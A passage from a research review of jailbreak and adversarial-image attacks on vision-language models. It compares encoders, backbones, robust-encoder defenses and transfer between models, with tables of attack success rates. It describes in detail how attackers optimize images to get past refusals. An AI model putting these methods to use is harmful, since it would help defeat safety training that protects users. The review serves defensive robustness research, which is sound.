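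Resizing images protects a model mainly against attackers who don't account for it. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes white-box degradation attacks on models that use Qwen2.5-VL's image processing. The standard image-processing code blocks the gradient, so the researchers replaced it with an equivalent that doesn't, then tested the finished images with the original code. Resizing also doesn't stop attackers who lack gradients. In the same paper, a search that used only the model's answer probabilities lowered one model's accuracy from 70.7 to 49.3 percent with 300 queries, though it did much less damage than the white-box attack.

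Weng and colleagues' comparison of two LLaVA versions is the closest thing to a jailbreak test of tiling. Before any extra safety tuning, both of their attacks succeeded little more than half as often on LLaVA-1.6-7B, which uses tiles, as on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has a fixed input size. These results are evidence against the idea that tiling makes a model much easier to jailbreak, but the two versions were also trained differently, so tiling may not have caused the improvement.

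No published experiment appears to run the same jailbreak attack on one model with tiling on and off. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) studies ordinary errors, without attacks, and compares a change in image size that alters how the model processes the image with a similar change that does not. Researchers could run a finer test by using the same pairs of sizes for jailbreak images, which would separate the effect of the layout from that of the number of pixels.

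### Types of vision encoder

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also compared four encoders at 224 pixels, again with Vicuna 7B as the backbone. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images paired with text, DINOv2 on images alone, and the fourth encoder on classifying labeled ImageNet photographs. The table gives COCO caption scores.

| Encoder | No attack | FGSM, 8/255 | Auto-PGD, 4/255 | Auto-PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
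| CLIP | 116.4 | 94.2 | 87.1 | 6.3 |
| SigLIP | 118.7 | 94.1 | 59.7 | 7.3 |
| DINOv2 | 104.8 | 81.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet classifier | 101.6 | 69.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that CLIP and SigLIP resist weak attacks better but lose most of this advantage under strong ones. But the convergence at 8/255 is partly a floor effect. At 4/255, the same Auto-PGD attack left CLIP with most of its score and DINOv2 with almost none. The choice of encoder therefore seems to matter, but only over a narrow range of perturbation budgets. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that CLIP and SigLIP benefited from training on a wider variety of images. Training with text may also have helped, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

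Encoders of the same general type can also differ in robustness. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, altered images to disrupt only the encoder, then measured how often the model's description matched the right caption. PGD at 8/255 reduced this rate from 36.6 to 13.1 percent for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which uses CLIP. The rate fell from 37.8 to 1.9 percent for InstructBLIP and from 32.3 to 1.4 percent for BLIP-2, both of which use EVA-CLIP. EVA-CLIP also lost more matching accuracy than CLIP when the encoders were tested without a language model, falling from 64.1 to 1.1 percent, compared with 57.7 to 10.4 percent for CLIP.

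This helps explain why InstructBLIP looked so much weaker than LLaVA in the connector experiments. A good part of the gap may come from EVA-CLIP, or its lower input resolution, rather than from the Q-Former. The encoder probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Under another attack, which penalizes large changes instead of capping them, EVA-CLIP kept a larger share of its accuracy than CLIP did, yet InstructBLIP still lost more than LLaVA.

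Cui and colleagues also found that the damage depends heavily on the question. On ScienceQA, whose questions include a lot of written context, attacks at the normal strength reduced the encoders' accuracy to below 1 percent but reduced the full models' accuracy by less than 7 percent. A model can answer some of these questions without relying on the image. None of these encoder comparisons measured jailbreaks. The unlimited jailbreak attack on the Prismatic models succeeded with every encoder tested, so none of the standard choices is a defense, but this result doesn't show which encoders are more resistant than others.

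The effect of encoder size is even less clear. Fox and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.2 Vision's larger encoder may have contributed to its smaller loss of accuracy, but they did not vary encoder size separately.

### Two encoders in one model

Some Prismatic models combine DINOv2 with CLIP or SigLIP, which improves ordinary performance. A second encoder might also protect a model by supplying correct information when the first fails. To test this, Bhagwatkar and colleagues gave an altered image to DINOv2 and the original image to the other encoder.

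With CLIP as the partner encoder, the caption score at 8/255 fell from 113.8 to 6.0 even though CLIP received a clean image, and to 6.2 when both encoders received the altered image. With SigLIP as the partner, the score fell from 125.9 to 25.2 and 24.2 respectively. A clean SigLIP input therefore preserved more of the model's ability than a clean CLIP input did, but the score was still only a fifth of the original.

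The gradient shows that a second encoder adds little protection. The backbone uses features from both encoders, so an attacker needs only one sensitive direction through either. The unaffected encoder helps only if the backbone has learned to ignore the other's features when the two conflict, and ordinary training does little to teach this.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues' experiment shows only that disturbing one encoder is enough to cause wrong answers. They conclude that an attacker needs to know only the weaker encoder, but the attack they define uses the full model's loss, so it also requires the connector and backbone.

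### Type and size of the language backbone

To compare model sizes, Bhagwatkar and colleagues paired the same 336-pixel CLIP encoder with Vicuna models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives scores without an attack and under Auto-PGD at 8/255.

| Test | 7B: no attack | 7B: attacked | 13B: no attack | 13B: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 119.0 | 12.5 | 123.7 | 7.0 |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.2 | 7.2 | 77.6 | 4.4 |
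| VizWiz questions | 39.9 | 9.3 | 41.2 | 7.5 |
| VQA v2 questions | 70.0 | 26.7 | 75.4 | 33.6 |
| OK-VQA questions | 59.2 | 15.7 | 62.9 | 23.1 |
| TextVQA questions | 36.7 | 8.1 | 40.0 | 10.5 |

Each model does better on three tests, but the larger model's leads are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. On OK-VQA, plain PGD lowered the larger model's score to 15.7, the same as the smaller model's, so its apparent lead came from a poor run of Auto-PGD. On VQA v2, most of its 6.8-point lead existed before the attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that size makes little difference because the attack corrupts the encoder's output, which a larger backbone can't repair.

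The conclusion about size rests on the results at 8/255 alone, because the published scores at the other budgets almost certainly contain copying errors. At 4/255, the scores for the two sizes are identical in 11 of 12 cases under PGD and Auto-PGD, and the larger model's scores under FGSM equal its scores without an attack. At 16/255, several scores appear to have been swapped between attacks. Both versions of the paper contain these same scores.

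The prompt mattered much more than model size. Adding a random string before the captioning instruction once the attack had finished raised the smaller model's COCO score under Auto-PGD from 12.5 to 94.6 and the larger model's from 7.0 to 111.7. When the attack accounted for the string, the scores were only 28.2 and 30.3. The altered images were evidently fitted to one exact prompt, so different wording could easily change a gap of a few points between models.

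The final paper also compares five backbones of about the same size, all with the 336-pixel CLIP encoder. Under Auto-PGD at 16/255, accuracy on VQA v2 was 32.4 percent for Mistral, 31.4 for Mistral Instruct, 28.0 for Llama 2, 27.1 for Llama 2 Chat and 20.0 for Vicuna. Vicuna was also the least accurate before the attack, at 70.0 percent against about 76 for the others. The similar scores of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat suggest that Meta's instruction and safety training did little to protect against wrong answers. The scores don't measure whether that training makes harmful answers harder to obtain.

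Jailbreak tests of model size also gave mixed results. The unlimited attack on the Prismatic models worked with backbones of 2 to 13 billion parameters. In Yin and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-1.5 without extra safety tuning, the compliance attack succeeded more often on the 7-billion-parameter version, and the toxic-sentence attack on the 13-billion-parameter version.

In *Con Instruction*, Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 at 7 and 13 billion parameters and InternVL, another open model family, at 13 and 34 billion. Their attack optimizes an image until its visual tokens resemble the words of a harmful request. It uses the encoder, the connector and the backbone's table of word vectors, but no gradient through the rest of the backbone. They report that larger models were more susceptible.

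The larger models were better at refusing the same requests in plain text. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, LLaVA-1.5-13B gave harmful answers 2.7 percent of the time, compared with 15.6 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version. For InternVL, the rates were 4.3 percent at 34 billion parameters and 8.5 percent at 13 billion. Yet the image attack succeeded most often on LLaVA-1.5-13B, at 81.3 percent on AdvBench and 86.6 percent on a second benchmark.

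A likely reason is that this attack relies on the model understanding an instruction hidden in an image, which larger models do better. The scoring also favors this result, because Geng and colleagues count an answer as a success only if it contains relevant harmful content. A small model that misreads the image or gives a vague answer therefore counts as resistant. An attack that optimizes the answer directly depends less on comprehension, so it may not show the same trend.

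## Experiments that replace the vision encoder with an attack-resistant one

None of the standard vision encoders in the Prismatic experiments stopped a jailbreak image. Several groups have trained encoders to resist altered images and used them to replace CLIP in LLaVA. In the best case, this cut toxic outputs under attack from 573 to 139 on about 1,200 prompts, so the encoder clearly matters. The size of its effect is harder to judge, because the protection weakens at large perturbation budgets and none of the jailbreak tests reports how much toxic text the same models produce with an ordinary image.

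### Adversarial training of an encoder

Adversarial training works much the same way for an encoder as for a language backbone. FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP*, starts from OpenAI's CLIP and solves this problem:

minimize over the new encoder φ: the largest ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_CLIP(x)‖² that any change δ within the budget can cause

The new encoder learns to give an altered image nearly the same features that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one. This shrinks the encoder's Jacobian E in the directions an attacker would use. FARE's training is short and needs only images, not labels or captions. Because the new features stay close to CLIP's, a developer can swap the encoder into a finished LLaVA without retraining anything else.

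*Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) presents a variant called Sim-CLIP+. It passes the clean and altered images through the same encoder and makes the two outputs as similar as possible. An encoder could satisfy this goal by giving every image the same features. To prevent that, the method holds one output fixed while it adjusts the other, then reverses the roles. The formula contains no term for the original CLIP, so the features presumably remain compatible only because training starts from CLIP.

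*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025) trains the encoder through a small but complete vision-language model. The training favors the model's description of a clean image over its description of the altered image. It changes only the encoder's weights, so the trained encoder also fits into larger models.

Other groups train encoders on attacked images at a much larger scale and don't require the features to match CLIP's. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) uses two existing encoders of this kind, ViT-H with 632 million parameters and ViT-G with one billion, compared with 304 million for LLaVA's CLIP. Their developers had trained them on attacked web images with captions, then on attacked ImageNet photographs. A connector made for CLIP doesn't work with their features, so Malik and colleagues trained a new one and fine-tuned Vicuna-7B along with it, following the LLaVA-1.5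 recipe.

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder called ΔCLIP from scratch on about 5.8 billion examples. Training took around a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. As a second defense, they also used attacked images during visual instruction tuning.

### Jailbreak tests with a direct attack

*Robust-LLaVA* contains the most informative jailbreak test. The test uses Qi and colleagues' toxic-sentence attack and counts an output as toxic if the Detoxify classifier scores it above 0.5. All five models start from Vicuna-7B. The developers of all four resistant encoders trained them with a budget of 4/255. Sim-CLIP is the earlier name for Hossain and Imteaj's method.

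| Encoder | Rest of the model | Toxic outputs, ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Standard LLaVA | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | Unchanged | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | Unchanged | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| ViT-H, trained at scale | Retrained | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| ViT-G, trained at scale | Retrained | 139 | 137 | 231 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text mislabels the 64/255 counts as 128/255, which makes FARE look protective at the largest budget. According to the appendix, the model with FARE produced 16 percent more toxic outputs at 128/255 than the one with CLIP.

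At 16/255, every replacement encoder cut toxic output by more than half. At 128/255, Sim-CLIP cut it by only 16 percent, while the encoders trained at scale still cut it by 50 and 57 percent. Some weakening is expected, because 128/255 is 32 times the budget used in training, and an encoder that ignores faint patterns must still respond to visible ones. Wang and colleagues noticed that, at 16/255, images optimized against their hardened models seemed to contain partial renderings of the text the attack was meant to produce. A budget of 128/255 allows far more of this visible content.

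The counts are also somewhat noisy. The CLIP model produced most toxic text at the smallest budget, and the paper gives no repeated runs.

### How much of the attack's effect disappears

The argument from these experiments is simple. If replacing only the encoder removes most of an attack's effect, then the weakness enters the model largely through the encoder. The relevant quantity is:

share removed = 1 − (a_new − b_new) / (a_CLIP − b_CLIP)

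Here a is the number of toxic outputs under attack and b the number with an ordinary image. *Robust-LLaVA* does not report b for any encoder, so the share can only be bounded under assumptions. Suppose b is the same for all the models and lies between 0 and 137, the lowest count in the table. The share removed is then:

| Encoder | ε = 16/255 | ε = 128/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FARE | 52–69% | None |
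| Sim-CLIP | 58–77% | 16–22% |
| ViT-G | 76–100% | 57–77% |

On these assumptions, the argument holds for all three encoders at 16/255 but only for ViT-G at 128/255. But the assumption of equal starting rates could easily be wrong for ViT-G, because its backbone was fine-tuned on different visual features. If that model writes less toxic text even with an ordinary photograph, part of its advantage does not come from resisting attacks. Running the same prompts with one unaltered image would settle this with little extra work.

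### Whether the attack was adapted to the new encoder

An image optimized against CLIP may fail on another encoder simply because it doesn't transfer. Hossain and Imteaj's test of Sim-CLIP+ has this weakness. They made one altered image for each perturbation budget on a LLaVA with a Llama 2 backbone, apparently with the original CLIP in place, and used it against every encoder. They also tested a LLaVA based on Vicuna-7B. The table gives the percentage of outputs on 100 prompts that had at least one toxic attribute. DiffPure, a separate defense, keeps CLIP but adds noise to the image and reconstructs it with an image-generating model.

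| Backbone | Encoder or defense | ε = 16/255 | ε = 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13B | CLIP | 43 | 62 |
| | CLIP with DiffPure | 38 | 33 |
| | FARE | 48 | 36 |
| | Sim-CLIP+ | 34 | 34 |
| Vicuna, 7B | CLIP | 52 | 65 |
| | CLIP with DiffPure | 40 | 42 |
| | FARE | 48 | 47 |
| | Sim-CLIP+ | 40 | 42 |

With only 100 prompts, each rate has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so most of the differences at 16/255 could be noise. The table also has errors. In several rows, including both CLIP rows at 16/255, the rate for "any" toxic attribute is lower than the rate for toxicity alone, which is impossible.

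The results are clearer at 128/255. Sim-CLIP+ and DiffPure reduced toxic output to almost the same rates, 33 to 34 percent with Llama 2 and 42 percent with Vicuna, although they work in quite different ways. These rates are probably close to those with an ordinary image, which Hossain and Imteaj do not report. If so, Sim-CLIP+ removed nearly all of the effect of this particular image.

Sim-CLIP did much worse against a direct attack. In *Robust-LLaVA*, the model with Sim-CLIP produced almost twice as many toxic outputs at 128/255 as at 16/255, whereas the rate in Hossain and Imteaj's test hardly changed.

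| Encoder | Change in toxic output at 128/255, image made on another model | Change at 128/255, direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| FARE | −28 to −42% | +16% |
| Sim-CLIP+ / Sim-CLIP | −35 to −45% | −16% |

The comparison is approximate because the two studies use different prompts and classifiers, but FARE is clearly helpful in one and harmful in the other. Much of the protection in Hossain and Imteaj's test therefore probably comes from jailbreak images failing to transfer. They also describe their training as "effectively obfuscating gradients", which would make jailbreak images harder to find without removing them.

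Their test usefully varies the encoder and the backbone separately. At 128/255, replacing CLIP with Sim-CLIP+ lowered the toxic rate by 28 points with Llama 2 and 23 with Vicuna. Using Llama 2 instead of Vicuna lowered it by 3 points with CLIP and 8 with Sim-CLIP+. The encoder made the larger difference here, but the backbones also differ in size, and they made the image on the Llama 2 model, which puts that model at a disadvantage.

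Even the direct test in *Robust-LLaVA* may be too easy to pass, because a new encoder, like extra safety tuning, could stop the toxic-sentence attack more readily than a compliance attack. Hossain and Imteaj tried Niu and colleagues' compliance attack at 16/255. With Sim-CLIP+, the attack's success rate fell from 28 to 15 percent on the Llama 2 model and from 34 to 19 percent on the Vicuna model. But they used only 25 requests, and they optimized the image on MiniGPT-4, so this was a transfer attack even against the original LLaVA.

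The closest thing to a direct compliance attack is a test in *Double Visual Defense* in which the attacker tries to make a model write one of six exact sentences. At 4/255, the attack succeeded every time with CLIP and never with any of the attack-resistant encoders. At 16/255, it succeeded 65 percent of the time with FARE and 27 percent with TeCoA, an older method that trains the encoder to match altered images with text. It succeeded 3 percent of the time on the model that combined ΔCLIP with the stronger version of adversarial instruction tuning. The test shows how much control an attacker has over the output, but it doesn't measure refusals because the six sentences aren't answers to harmful requests.

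### Changes to the connector and backbone

ViT-G protected best against jailbreaks, but Malik and colleagues had retrained the connector and backbone to work with it. The CLIP model went through the same training recipe, so extra training alone can't explain the difference. Still, the backbone may have become less responsive to images in general when it was trained with ViT-G. FARE and Sim-CLIP, which were swapped in without changing the rest of the model, gave much less protection. But ViT-G is also larger and had far more adversarial training, so this comparison can't show how much the retraining contributed.

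Wang and colleagues' results separate two of these factors. One of their models uses ΔCLIP with ordinary instruction tuning, and another adds attacked images to the tuning. Under a degradation attack at 8/255, accuracy on VQA v2 was 41.1 percent for the first and 52.4 percent for the second, compared with zero for ordinary LLaVA. Most of the gain came with the new encoder, but the later parts of the model contributed too. The difference between ordinary and adversarial tuning can be much larger in the exact-sentence test. At 16/255, the attack made the model with ordinary tuning produce one of the six sentences 90 percent of the time, but never made the model with the stronger adversarial tuning produce it.

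### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A new encoder could also reduce harmful output by conveying less of the image. A model that received no visual information would be immune to jailbreak images, but it could not do any task that depends on an image. Scores on unaltered images give some idea of how much information is lost. TextVQA consists of questions about text in photographs, so it is especially sensitive to lost detail.

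| Study | Encoder | COCO captions | VQA v2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) | CLIP | 126.5 | 75.7 | 44.1 |
| | FARE | 117.3 | 66.6 | 33.4 |
| | Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 65.1 | 24.9 |
| | ViT-H | 108.4 | 66.4 | 25.1 |
| | ViT-G | 110.4 | 68.0 | 24.3 |
| Malik and colleagues (2026) | CLIP | 121.3 | 75.5 | 42.9 |
| | FARE | 108.7 | 67.1 | 31.0 |
| | ViT-L, trained at scale | 120.3 | 72.4 | 39.0 |

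The encoders that best resisted jailbreaks scored more than 40 percent lower than CLIP on TextVQA. Hossain and Imteaj report almost no loss in performance for Sim-CLIP+, and small gains on some tests, but they measured only captioning and general-knowledge questions. On the same general-knowledge test, *Robust-LLaVA* reports a 6-point drop for Sim-CLIP.

One version of the HADES attack gives some evidence that lost detail contributes to the protection. Its images contain harmful words and a harmful picture, but no gradient-optimized pixel pattern. In *Robust-LLaVA*, its success rate fell from 62 percent with CLIP to 56 percent with FARE and Sim-CLIP, 48 percent with ViT-G and 45 percent with ViT-H, even though resistance to small pixel changes shouldn't help much against it. A likely reason is that models with the attack-resistant encoders are worse at reading the words. That can't be the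 only reason, because Sim-CLIP scored about as low as ViT-G on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, but gave less protection.

Wang and colleagues suspect the same problem with TeCoA. It resisted the exact-sentence attack better than FARE at 16/255, but its captions fitted the images worst of all the resistant encoders, even at 4/255. They suggest that the model tends to ignore the image, and warn that judging models by a low attack success rate favors those that refuse or give irrelevant answers.

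A model can resist attacks that cause wrong answers without losing this much visual accuracy. With ΔCLIP and ordinary instruction tuning, LLaVA scored 75.9 on VQA v2 and 45.1 on TextVQA, compared with 76.6 and 46.1 with CLIP. Under a degradation attack at 4/255, its caption score was 100.1, while the model with CLIP scored 4.4. Wang and colleagues ran no jailbreak test, so it remains open whether a model can also resist jailbreaks without this loss. The stronger version of their second defense noticeably lowered the TextVQA score, to 38.9.

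### Staying close to CLIP

Malik and colleagues (2026) argue that methods such as FARE are limited because they keep the encoder's features close to CLIP's. They mainly support this by comparing FARE with an encoder trained at scale, both the same size as CLIP and run at 336 pixels. Under their strongest degradation attack at 8/255, the average caption score was 1.1 with CLIP, 13.0 with FARE and 41.6 with the encoder trained at scale. Average accuracy on questions was 0, 14.2 and 25.9 percent, respectively.

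This comparison rules out encoder size and resolution as explanations, which the 2025 paper could not do. But it doesn't isolate the effect of closeness to CLIP, because the better encoder also trained on far more attacked images, and the rest of the model was then trained to use its features. AdPO, which works through the model's descriptions instead of directly matching CLIP's features, reached a similar limit in their tests. It too was trained only on ImageNet, so the small training set may matter as much as the constraint.

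Independence from CLIP is not enough on its own. A smaller encoder trained on attacked ImageNet photographs, without any text, had an average caption score of 7.3, lower than FARE's. Malik and colleagues explain this with a preliminary test in which they fitted a single linear map from each encoder's features to CLIP's. With this map, the encoders trained on attacked images and captions could still match pictures to words, even under a weak attack, while those trained only on ImageNet were much worse at it. The features apparently have to carry the kind of information that language describes, but they don't have to be CLIP's.

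The 2026 paper also reports a jailbreak test of its new encoder, but the counts are identical to those for ViT-H in *Robust-LLaVA* in every category and at every attack budget. They can't serve as independent evidence until someone repeats the test. Repeating it would be valuable because the new encoder keeps most of CLIP's ordinary accuracy.

### The encoder and backbone as parts of one path

Tests in *Robust-LLaVA* of models with two encoders side by side support the idea that the weakness enters through the encoder. Under attack at 4/255, a model with ViT-G alone kept a caption score of 93.2, but adding the ordinary CLIP lowered it to 18.1, close to the 12.4 of a model with CLIP alone. As in the Prismatic models with two encoders, one sensitive encoder was enough for the attack to succeed.

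In the other experiment, Malik and colleagues (2026) kept the ordinary CLIP and trained the connector and backbone on attacked images. The average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strong attack still reduced the score to zero. Wang and colleagues tried something similar with CLIP, and their model didn't work at all. Both groups succeeded only when they started from a resistant encoder.

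This seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' finding that adversarial training of the language backbone alone can stop most jailbreak images. The results probably differ because the attacks have different goals. Once an altered image has destroyed the information needed for a correct caption, the backbone can't recover it. But a harmful request is usually in the text, so the backbone can refuse it even when the encoder's output is badly disturbed.

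The two findings are also mathematically compatible. Because the gradient is a product of Jacobians, a defense that shrinks either the encoder's or the backbone's Jacobian by three-quarters in the relevant directions shrinks the gradient by three-quarters. One study could then attribute 75 percent of the effect to the encoder and another could attribute 75 percent to the backbone, and both measurements would be correct. The protection gained by replacing the encoder therefore doesn't limit how much a better backbone could provide.

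## What transfer between models shows about shared weaknesses

Optimizing an image on one model and trying it on others takes less work than replacing an encoder or retraining a backbone. In the largest test of this kind, Schaeffer and colleagues found that nearly all their images failed on every model except the ones they were optimized on. Sharing an encoder or a backbone made no difference, though one might have expected more transfer between models with the same encoder if that encoder made them easy to jailbreak. Other groups report success rates above 80 percent on some models they did not optimize on, but much of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies counted successes.

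### What success and failure can show

Suppose two models share an encoder e but have different connectors, c₁ and c₂. An attack on the first model finds an image x′ for which the visual tokens c₁(e(x′)) make the backbone comply. The second model turns the same features into the tokens c₂(e(x′)), which may be very different. The image can therefore fail on the second model even if a different image would jailbreak it through the same encoder. So a failed transfer doesn't rule out a weakness in the shared encoder, and the same reasoning applies to a shared backbone.

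Successful transfer is evidence that models share a weakness, as long as the adversarial image jailbreaks the target model more often than an ordinary picture does. To trace the weakness to one component, such as the language backbone, researchers also need to see more transfer between models that share that component than between models that don't.

Weaknesses in encoders do carry over to complete models when the attacker has a simpler aim than jailbreaking. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, images made with pretrained encoders alone often led complete models to describe a scene the attacker chose. Changing how a model describes an image apparently requires less knowledge of the parts after the encoder than getting it to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

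### Transfer between Prismatic models

Schaeffer and colleagues used the Prismatic models, which differ in known ways. They first tried each image on models other than the one they had attacked, then looked for transfer between increasingly similar models. The scores are Claude 3 Opus's ratings of how harmful and useful the answers were, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Attacked model → tested model | Score without attack | Score with transferred image |
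|---|---|---|
| One model → others, with or without a shared encoder or backbone | Varies | Little or no change |
| Eight varied models at once → models outside the group | Varies | Little or no change |
| Same starting weights; tested model has extra training data | About 15% | 40–60% |
| Same model after one pass through the data → after three passes | About 30% | About 40% |
| Same starting weights; one training stage → two stages | Not stated | No transfer |

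In the third and fourth comparisons, the images scored about 87.5 percent on the attacked model. If that model also started at about 15 percent in the third comparison, the transferred image kept between a third and three-fifths of its effect. In the fourth comparison, transfer weakened as training continued. After three passes, the remaining rise was 10 points, which is no larger than the random variation the researchers saw on many models without an attack.

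The last comparison is the most informative about architecture. Both models began with the same encoder, Vicuna backbone and random connector weights, but only the two-stage model had an initial stage that trained the connector alone. An image that jailbroke the one-stage model had no effect on the two-stage model.

The encoder stays frozen in both models, so the altered image produces the same features in each. The difference must arise later, in how the connector translates those features or how the backbone has learned to process them. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way a model passes visual information to its backbone is critical to transfer. Their experiment can't separate the connector's effect from the backbone's, since training changed both.

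One possible explanation is that training on ordinary images leaves part of the connector's behavior undetermined. A jailbreak image may produce features very unlike those of photographs, and how the connector handles them could depend on its starting weights and the course of its training. Two models could then respond alike to every photograph but differently to a jailbreak image. This would explain why shared starting weights helped transfer and a different training schedule did not, although nobody appears to have tested it directly.

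Closely related models share weaknesses that an attack on only one of them can miss. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimized an image on eight close relatives of a target model, it also scored near the maximum on the target. Optimizing on two relatives worked less well. Even the eight-model attack failed when the target was the two-stage model, which again suggests that the learned connection between image and language affects transfer.

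### Text attacks on the same models

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that an attack transfers when it changes data that all models receive, but usually not when it changes a model's internal representations, because each model arranges those differently.

They prove this for a simple case. Let one network compute f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w is a set of output weights. A second network represents the input as Q⁻¹φ(x) and uses the output weights Qᵀw, so it gives the same output for every input. Any change to x then affects both networks equally. But a change δ to the internal representation shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the strongest attack on the first network has an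 average effect on the second, relative to its original effect, of about:

√(2 / πH)

For a seven-billion-parameter Vicuna, whose vectors have width H = 4,096, that is about 1.2 percent. The effect is as likely to go in the wrong direction as in the right one.

On this view, text is the shared data, and an image acts more like a change to the backbone's internal state. To test this, Gupta and colleagues optimized text strings, without any image, on pairs of Prismatic models and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with some sign that the strings worked better on models with the same backbone. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for a text attack on Mistral. The attack succeeded on 74 percent of requests against the Mistral version of LLaVA-1.6, 53 percent against InstructBLIP and 34 percent against Idefics3, which has a Llama 3 backbone.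 Models with the same backbone therefore probably share weaknesses, even though the image tests on Prismatic models did not reveal them.

The comparison between images and internal representations is imperfect because an attacker changes pixels, and every model receives the same pixels. Gupta and colleagues' algebra implies that two models that computed the same function of image and text would share every jailbreak image. The failed transfers therefore mean that the Prismatic models compute different functions, at least for heavily altered images. Gupta and colleagues also report that image jailbreaks can transfer when the vectors leaving the two models' connectors are arranged similarly enough, which supports the idea that the mismatch arises at the connector.

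### Toxic output on three released models

Qi and colleagues reported transfer between all three of their models. Images made on MiniGPT-4 raised the rate of toxic output from 34.2 to 57.5 percent on InstructBLIP and from 9.2 to 17.9 percent on LLaVA. These figures come from the most successful of four images for each pair, one for each perturbation limit. The full results look less uniform:

| Attacked model → tested model | No attack | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 | No limit | Average change |
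|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 → InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 57.5 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 50.7 | +20.8 |
| InstructBLIP → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 49.5 | 52.4 | 41.2 | +10.3 |
| LLaVA → InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 33.7 | 34.3 | 35.5 | 46.5 | +3.3 |
| LLaVA → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 44.8 | 29.7 | 30.8 | 31.5 | −0.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 → LLaVA | 9.2 | 17.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 6.5 | +2.9 |
| InstructBLIP → LLaVA | 9.2 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 6.6 | +2.3 |

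Transfer between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP is fairly consistent. In the four pairs that involve LLaVA, only one image per pair had a clear effect, and the other 12 images changed the toxic rate by between −5.1 and +3.1 points. Choosing the best image for each pair made the LLaVA transfers look much more reliable than they were.

One would expect this pattern if shared parts helped attacks transfer. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP have the same encoder, a similar Q-Former and closely related Vicuna backbones, while this version of LLaVA differs in all three parts. The two Q-Formers probably also share some training history, since MiniGPT-4 uses BLIP-2's Q-Former and InstructBLIP was developed from BLIP-2. That would make the pair somewhat like the Prismatic models with the same starting weights. But because the two models share so much, the result can't show which part the images exploited.

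A stronger attack on the original model did not make transfer more likely. The images from MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP worked best on LLaVA under the smallest limit on image changes, and slightly lowered its toxic rate when there was no limit. Gupta and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers, where larger changes made an attack more effective on the original network but no better at transferring.

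A model can also produce toxic text without dropping a refusal. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that toxicity rose on other models in this study but say the study did not demonstrate a full jailbreak transfer.

### Compliance rates without a baseline

Niu and colleagues optimized images on several versions of MiniGPT-4 at once, with Vicuna and Llama 2 backbones, then tested the images on four other models. The table gives the percentage of 100 new requests that counted as successes. In a direct answer, the model gave harmful content in response to the request.

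| Tested model | Average for one image | Two images combined | Direct answers, two images combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 42 | 59 | 59 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 30 | 59 | 25 |
| InstructBLIP | 19 | 33 | 6 |
| LLaVA | 21 | 28 | 28 |

The combined figures apparently count a request as a success if either image worked, which nearly doubles the rate for MiniGPT-v2. In more than half of that model's successes and most of InstructBLIP's, the answer partly described the image or only repeated the request. InstructBLIP shares the most with the attacked models but gave the fewest direct answers, so these results do not follow the pattern in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

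Niu and colleagues give no rates for ordinary images. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the rate for LLaVA, around 25 percent, is close to what they measured on their own models without an attack. They also gave LLaVA, with no image, a request that Niu and colleagues had used to illustrate successful transfer, and it gave almost the same harmful answer. One example can't explain all the reported successes, but without a baseline, readers can't tell how many of them the adversarial images caused.

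The study by Lin and colleagues has the same problem and also allows many more attempts. They optimized images on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a limit of 32/255, tried up to 100 images on each request, and counted the request as a success if any image worked. The table covers their ordinary gradient attack on three collections of harmful requests, plus a test with one image per request.

| Tested model | MaliciousInstruct, one image | MaliciousInstruct, up to 100 | AdvBench, up to 100 | HADES, up to 100 |
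|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 26% | 61% | 35.2% | 70.0% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | 53% | 84% | 25.6% | 48.7% |
| Idefics3 (Llama 3) | 36% | 53% | 29.8% | 63.1% |

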